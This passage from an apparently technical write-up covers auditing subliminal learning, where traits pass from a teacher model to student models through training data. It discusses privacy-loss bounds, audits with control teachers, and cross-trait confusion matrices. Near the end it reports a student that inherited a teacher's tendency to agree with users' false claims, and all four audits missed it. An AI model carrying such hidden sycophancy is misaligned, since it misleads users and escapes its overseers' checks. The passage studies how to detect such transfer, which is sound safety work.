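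The required σ falls to about 180. A skill with an average push of a = 0.1 would then have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.8 instead of 0.07, so the noise would still be slightly stronger than its signal. This is an estimate. A guarantee would require a proof that the difference stays this small on every path training could take. The developer would also need the control teacher's replies to measure the difference.

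### What a trait audit would look like

An audit for traits would vary the whole teacher instead of a single example. The auditor would use the same prompts to generate many datasets from a teacher with the trait and many from a control teacher, and train one student on each dataset. The auditor would then ask every student the same questions and flag those whose answers score above a threshold. That threshold has to be chosen using a separate set of students.

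Suppose the auditor trains 50 students of each kind and flags 45 students of the cat-loving teacher and 5 controls. With 95% confidence, the true flag rate is at least 78% for the teacher's students and at most 22% for the controls, so the teacher's trait raises the chance of a flag by at least 56 percentage points. The privacy loss for the whole teacher is then at least μ = 1.56, which would refute a claimed guarantee of μ = 1.36.

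Now suppose the auditor flags five students in each group. The true rates could still differ by up to 18 percentage points. With more students, the auditor could narrow this range to a useful statistical limit on how often these teachers' students exceed this threshold on these questions. Unlike a differential privacy guarantee for the whole teacher, this limit would not cover other questions or other teachers.

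Such an audit requires training many models. Even if it separates 50 students from 50 controls without error, it shows only that ε is at least about 2.6 for the whole teacher. The single-run method is hard to adapt to traits because it relies on thousands of canaries that an auditor can include or leave out independently. Each canary would have to be a separate teacher with its own trait, and the traits could interfere with each other in the student.

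### Testing more than the named trait

Asking students only about the teacher's own trait can miss transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measures transfer with a table with one row for each teacher's trait and one column for each trait a student might express. Each entry is the average increase, over ten questions, in the log probability the student assigns to an answer. A rise from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as a rise from 5% to 50%.

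The researchers filled in such tables for 30 combinations of model, kind of trait and training data, with 30 traits in each. In 678 of the 900 rows, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 rows, a trait from the same group, such as a colour of similar hue, gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". An auditor who asked only about emerald might see a small change and conclude that little had transferred.

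The opposite mistake is to take ordinary drift from fine-tuning for transfer. A confusion matrix, which tests every student for every trait, helps to tell the two apart. The invented example below shows changes from the base model in percentage points:

| Teacher's favourite | Students naming cats | Students naming dogs | Students naming owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | +14 | +10 | 0 |
| Dogs | +2 | +10 | 0 |
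| Owls | +2 | +10 | +12 |

If the auditor tested only each teacher's own animal, all three preferences would appear to have transferred. The middle column shows that every student names dogs more often, even when its teacher had no preference for dogs, so the 10-point gain under the teacher that prefers dogs is probably drift. The cat and owl preferences did transfer. Some students may also gain on every animal, which would appear as a high row rather than a high column.

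*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* removes both patterns by adjusting each entry for its row and column averages. After that, transfer to related traits was still stronger on average than transfer to unrelated ones in all 30 settings. A matched control is still useful, because a shift that every teacher causes but a control does not would look like drift in the matrix.

Testing more traits also produces more false alarms. In a table of 30 by 30 traits, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 45 entries even if nothing had transferred. Madl's tool, which looks for words a student has become unusually likely to use, corrects for the number of words it tests. Its threshold is set using placebo students trained on clean data.

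Whether even a broad search finds a trait depends on how the trait is stored in the student. Madl's tool works for preferences that show up in the probabilities of single words. Madl also trained students on a teacher that tends to agree with users' false claims, excluding the words that mark agreement or correction from the training objective. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and all four audits that Madl tried missed it in both model families tested.
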